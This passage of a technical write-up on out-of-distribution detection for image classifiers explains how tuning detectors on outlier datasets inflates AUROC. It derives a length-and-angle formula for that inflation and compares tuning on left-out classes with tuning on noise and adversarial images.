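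Kim and Yoon had already tried dividing the variance by the smallest distance, which ranks images exactly as VarRatio does. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, this ratio had an average AUROC of 88.4%, compared with 88.2% for their tuned version. The variance cannot replace the distance, because on its own it averaged only 59.9% across three ImageNet networks.

VarRatio is a strong baseline on average. It beats the *Mahalanobis++* score on 16 of the 17 architectures, and its average AUROC on ImageNet is 89.1%, compared with 87.3% for *Mahalanobis++*. It does worse than MSP on the CIFAR-100 near-OOD datasets, at 76.5% compared with 78.1%.

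### How much of the gain survives

Lee and Kang compare fits that range from a single constant to a network with hundreds of thousands of weights. Some use 13 summary scores, such as the smallest distance, the variance of the distances and the gap between the two largest logits. The linear fits use ridge regression, which penalises large weights. In the table, the AUROC before each arrow is for the same dataset, and the one after it is for a held-out dataset.

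| What the fit uses | Fitted values | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (VarRatio) | 0 | 89.13% | 80.84% |
| The constant $\alpha$ | 1 | 89.91% → 89.39% | 82.28% → 80.75% |
| 13 summary scores, linear | 13 | 92.09% → 90.15% | 85.23% → 80.42% |
| 13 summary scores, network | About 140,000 | 93.37% → 89.84% | 87.62% → 79.77% |
| All features, linear | One per feature | 98.91% → 91.65% | 94.51% → 74.70% |
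| All features, network | About 660,000 | 99.08% → 91.41% | 94.21% → 74.54% |

On ImageNet, the linear fit on all features seems to gain 9.8 points over VarRatio, but the gain shrinks to 2.5 points when whole datasets are held out. On CIFAR-100, the same test turns an apparent gain of 13.7 points into a loss of 6.1.

On ImageNet, the held-out linear fit still beats VarRatio on all 11 networks. Someone with an ImageNet classifier and several outlier datasets would therefore do well to fit on them, as long as they don't expect an AUROC of 99%. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, VarRatio is the better choice.

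The gap is larger in FPR95, with the threshold set on ID data. On ImageNet, the FPR95 of the linear fit on all features rises from 5.0% in the same-dataset test to 35.3% in the held-out test, compared with 41.7% for VarRatio. On CIFAR-100, it rises from 26.2% to 79.8%, compared with 72.7% for VarRatio.

Inflation is positive on every outlier dataset. For the linear fit on all ImageNet features, it is largest on SSB-hard, at 15.1 points. SSB-hard also provides separate evidence that the fit recognises datasets rather than new classes. About 42% of its images show ImageNet objects, which should limit a detector of new classes to an AUROC of about 79%. But the same-dataset fit averages 98.9% over five datasets, so it must reach at least 94.5% on SSB-hard, even if it scores 100% on the other four. It must therefore be flagging many pictures of known classes because they look like the rest of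 SSB-hard.

### One constant from a designated dataset

Papers that follow OpenOOD usually choose their settings on a designated dataset, OpenImage-O for ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet for CIFAR-100. Lee and Kang chose $\alpha$ this way and compared the result with that of an $\alpha$ chosen on the other test datasets. The average AUROC was almost the same, at 89.40% and 89.41% on ImageNet and 80.74% and 80.73% on CIFAR-100, so this comparison shows no inflation from using the designated dataset.

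This comparison differs from the others, though, because for four of the five ImageNet test datasets, neither choice of $\alpha$ used the dataset under test, so there was little opportunity for inflation. When Lee and Kang chose $\alpha$ on half of the target dataset, even fitting this one number inflated the result by 0.5 points on ImageNet and 1.5 on CIFAR-100.

The result supports choosing a single constant on a designated dataset, but the constant gains little. It beats VarRatio by 0.3 points on ImageNet and trails it by 0.1 points on CIFAR-100.

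### Sorted and unsorted distances

Overfitting is an obvious possible cause, since a detector with more fitted values can adapt more closely to its outliers. To test this, Lee and Kang kept the 13 summary scores as input and increased the number of fitted values from 13 to about 540,000. On ImageNet, the same-dataset AUROC rose from 92.1% to 93.4%, while the held-out AUROC fell from 90.2% to 89.8%. Inflation rose by 1.6 points, much less than the difference in inflation between linear fits on the 13 summary scores and on all features.

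Lee and Kang attribute most of the inflation to class identity, meaning which known classes an image resembles. They tested this by fitting a linear model to each image's distances to all the classes, either in a fixed class order or sorted from smallest to largest. Sorting keeps the same numbers but hides which class each one belongs to.

Suppose a classifier has three equally common classes, and every ID image is at distance 10 from its own class and 40 from the other two. Images in outlier dataset P are at distance 25 from class 1, and images in outlier dataset Q are at distance 25 from class 3. Images in both datasets are at distance 40 from the remaining two classes.

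| Images | Average distances to classes 1, 2, 3 | Average distances, sorted |
|---|---|---|
| ID | 30, 30, 30 | 10, 40, 40 |
| Dataset P | 25, 40, 40 | 25, 40, 40 |
| Dataset Q | 40, 40, 25 | 25, 40, 40 |

In class order, P differs from the ID average by (−5, 10, 10) and Q by (10, 10, −5). If the distances of ID images spread equally in every direction, the best linear score for detecting P uses −5, 10 and 10 as its weights. It raises the average score of P's images by 225. For Q the change is

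$$(-5)(10) + (10)(10) + (10)(-5) = 0$$

so Q's images get the same average score as ID images. After sorting, both datasets differ from ID images by (15, 0, 0), and a fit on either one works on the other.

The next table gives the results for the real networks. Both inputs also include the overall length of the feature vector, in units of the training features' spread.

| Input to the linear fit | ImageNet | Inflation | CIFAR-100 | Inflation |
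|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted distances | 92.05% → 88.94% | 3.1 | 86.85% → 80.02% | 6.8 |
| Distances in class order | 98.44% → 90.11% | 8.3 | 92.95% → 76.12% | 16.8 |

Distances in class order produced more inflation than sorted distances on all 17 architectures, although both fits had the same number of weights. When Lee and Kang reduced each input to 13 random combinations of its numbers, the difference on ImageNet grew, with inflation of 2.3 points for sorted distances and 11.5 points for distances in class order.

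Sorting also puts the smallest distance first, where a linear fit can give it its own weight. A linear fit on distances in class order can't pick out the smallest one, so it may have to rely on class identity instead. This limitation is probably not the main cause of the inflation. A network can compute the smallest distance from the features, yet on ImageNet the network on all features had an inflation of 7.7 points, slightly more than the linear fit's 7.3.

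Class identity can still help detect new outliers. On ImageNet, distances kept in class order did better than sorted ones on nine of the 11 networks, even in the held-out test. Sorting hides the classes, which makes the reported AUROC more trustworthy but doesn't always improve the detector.

### Inflation as a length and an angle

For a linear score, the gap between the two protocols has a simple formula. Let $\mu_{\text{ID}}$ and $\mu_t$ be the average inputs for ID images and for outlier dataset $t$. The displacement of the dataset is

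$$\Delta_t = \mu_t - \mu_{\text{ID}}$$

Assume that ID images and outliers have the same covariance $\Sigma$. A linear score with weights $w$ then separates the two groups by

$$d' = \frac{w^\top \Delta_t}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma w}}$$

This is the difference between their average scores, in standard deviations. It helps to measure lengths and angles in units of the data's spread too, using the inner product $\langle a,b\rangle = a^\top\Sigma^{-1}b$ and the length $\lVert a\rVert = \sqrt{\langle a,a\rangle}$.

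The best weights for detecting dataset $t$ are $w = \Sigma^{-1}\Delta_t$. Substituting them gives

$$d'_{\text{same}} = \frac{\Delta_t^\top\Sigma^{-1}\Delta_t}{\sqrt{\Delta_t^\top\Sigma^{-1}\Delta_t}} = \lVert\Delta_t\rVert$$

The held-out fit uses $\bar\Delta$, the average displacement of the other outlier datasets, and its weights are $\Sigma^{-1}\bar\Delta$. If $\theta_t$ is the angle between $\Delta_t$ and $\bar\Delta$, then

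$$d'_{\text{held out}} = \frac{\langle\bar\Delta,\Delta_t\rangle}{\lVert\bar\Delta\rVert} = \lVert\Delta_t\rVert\cos\theta_t$$

Subtracting the two results gives the formula:

$$d'_{\text{same}} - d'_{\text{held out}} = \lVert\Delta_t\rVert\,(1-\cos\theta_t)$$

If the target dataset differs from ID images in the same direction as the other outlier datasets, the cosine is 1 and the fit keeps all of its gain. In the three-class example, P and Q are at right angles when the distances are in class order, so none of the gain survives.

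The next table applies the formula to Lee and Kang's averages for ImageNet. The two inputs are the 13 summary scores, which hide class identity, and 13 random directions in the feature space, which don't.

| Input | Length | Cosine | Predicted gap in $d'$ | Measured gap in $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 summary scores | 1.61 | 0.891 | 1.61 × 0.109 = 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 13 random directions | 0.55 | 0.403 | 0.55 × 0.597 = 0.33 | 0.41 |

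The summary scores separate outliers from ID images by nearly three times as much as the random directions do, but lose less in the held-out test because the outlier datasets lie in similar directions. The difference in loss looks larger in AUROC, which equals $\Phi(d'/\sqrt2)$ if the scores are Gaussian, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. By this formula, AUROC falls from 87% to 84% for the summary scores and from 65% to 56% for the random directions. These values come from averages over networks and datasets, so the drops only roughly match the measured inflation of 1.9 and 10.9 points.

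Across 274 combinations of input and ImageNet network, the rank correlation between predicted and measured gaps was 0.973. The formula predicts the size of the gaps less accurately. The measured gap ranged from about three quarters of the predicted gap for fits with many inputs to five thirds for fits with few.

Someone with several outlier datasets can therefore estimate the inflation of a linear fit without running both protocols. They still need images from each dataset to calculate its displacement, so they can't use the formula to predict how well a detector will do on a kind of outlier they haven't collected.

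### Other sources of inflation

The formula applies to any input whose displacement changes direction between outlier datasets, whether or not class identity causes the change. The nearest-class distances in the 2018 Mahalanobis detector don't reveal the class, yet Techapanurak and colleagues found that the detector's AUROC on SVHN could drop sharply when it was fitted on other datasets. The layer that is useful in that detector can change from one outlier dataset to another. Lee and Kang's fits don't combine distances from different layers, so their results don't show how common this problem is.

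Techapanurak and colleagues also fitted on one dataset at a time, which makes the loss larger. Lee and Kang varied the number of outlier datasets in the held-out fit, using distances in class order:

| Datasets in the held-out fit | Inflation, ImageNet | Inflation, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.7 | 25.9 |
| 2 | 10.6 | 22.4 |
| 3 | 9.1 | 20.0 |
| 4 | 8.3 | 18.4 |
| 5 | – | 16.8 |

The inflation was still falling at the largest number of datasets available on each benchmark. A much broader collection of outliers might lower it further, as the successes of Outlier Exposure suggest, but five or six datasets are too few to test this.

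Lee and Kang list other limits. They tested only ridge regression and one type of network, on two benchmarks, and couldn't retrain the public ImageNet networks to measure how much the results vary between training runs. The formula describes the size of the inflation but doesn't explain why some inputs reveal more about class identity than others.

### Tuning without outlier data

A detector with no settings avoids the problem. VarRatio is one, and Guglielmo and Masana (2026) propose another in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Their detector sorts an image's activations by size and replaces them with a fixed profile taken from ID data. Many other detectors have a constant to choose, and Kim and Yoon acknowledge that outlier data for choosing theirs will rarely be available in deployment.

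Researchers often tune detectors on artificial outliers, such as random noise or adversarial images, instead of real ones. Lee and colleagues used adversarial images in 2018. *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) used them for every detector in its comparison that needed tuning, on the grounds that they give more realistic estimates than real outliers.

Known classes can also stand in for unknown ones. Vyas, Jammalamadaka and colleagues (2018), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using an Ensemble of Self Supervised Leave-out Classifiers*, divided the training classes into five groups and trained five networks, each treating a different group as outliers. The researchers still chose their settings on a real outlier dataset, iSUN.

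Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, use left-out classes for the tuning itself:

1. Choose some of the known classes at random and train a new copy of the classifier without them.
2. Treat images of the left-out classes as outliers and images of the remaining classes as ID data.
3. Repeat this with other random choices of classes, and find the detector settings with the best average AUROC over all the copies.
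4. Use those settings on the original classifier, which knows every class.

Leaving out more classes gives a broader sample of outliers but makes the classifier less like the original. Mondal and colleagues try several numbers of left-out classes and keep the one that gives the best result on freshly drawn images of the same classes. This rule could favour left-out classes that are easy to detect over ones that resemble the outliers the detector will be used on.

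They compared tuning on left-out classes with tuning on Gaussian noise and on adversarial images, for five detectors. ReAct, ASH and KNN each have one setting to tune. VRA and PLF reshape the activations with a piecewise function, which has three settings in VRA and seven in PLF. The table shows the number of test datasets on which tuning on left-out classes gave the highest AUROC. The CIFAR column covers two classifiers and the ImageNet column covers three.

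| Detector | Settings | CIFAR, out of 12 | ImageNet, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 1 | 9 | 4 |
| ASH | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| KNN | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| VRA | 3 | 10 | 7 |
| PLF | 7 | 10 | 12 |

The advantage is clearest for PLF, the detector with the most settings. Some of the other wins are too small to mean much. KNN, for example, won all six tests with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, but by less than 0.1 points each time.

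Tuning on noise worked particularly badly for the two detectors with several settings. With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset and MNIST as the outliers, PLF reached 51.8% after tuning on noise, 76.6% after tuning on adversarial images and 78.7% after tuning on left-out classes. These detectors can adapt to features of noise that real images don't have.

Mondal and colleagues call their results with left-out classes generally comparable to those with OpenOOD's designated outliers. This is somewhat generous for VRA and PLF, which both did worse with left-out classes on the far-OOD group of all four benchmarks, by up to 3.4 points. Results on near-OOD data were mixed. PLF gained 1.3 points on ImageNet-1K but lost 3.0 on CIFAR-10.

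One likely reason is that left-out classes come from the same image collection as the ID data, so they differ from it in content but not in general appearance. A detector tuned on them can't learn to use the differences in appearance that make far-OOD images easy to find. The comparison also favours the designated outliers on ImageNet, where OpenImage-O is used for both tuning and testing.

The method also takes a lot of compute. The CIFAR-100 experiments required 80 extra classifiers, because they varied the number of left-out classes across eight values and made ten random choices of classes for each. Mondal and colleagues report about 30 minutes per experiment on a workstation, but they tested only convolutional networks and expect transformers to need more compute.

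Lee and Kang tried to choose $\alpha$ by retraining classifiers on subsets of the classes, as Mondal and colleagues do. On CIFAR-100, the resulting detector did worse than VarRatio, and the chosen $\alpha$ varied about tenfold depending on which classes they left out. Mondal and colleagues average over many random choices of classes, which should make $\alpha$ more stable. Averaging would not help if held-out classes from the same dataset need a different $\alpha$ than images from other datasets.
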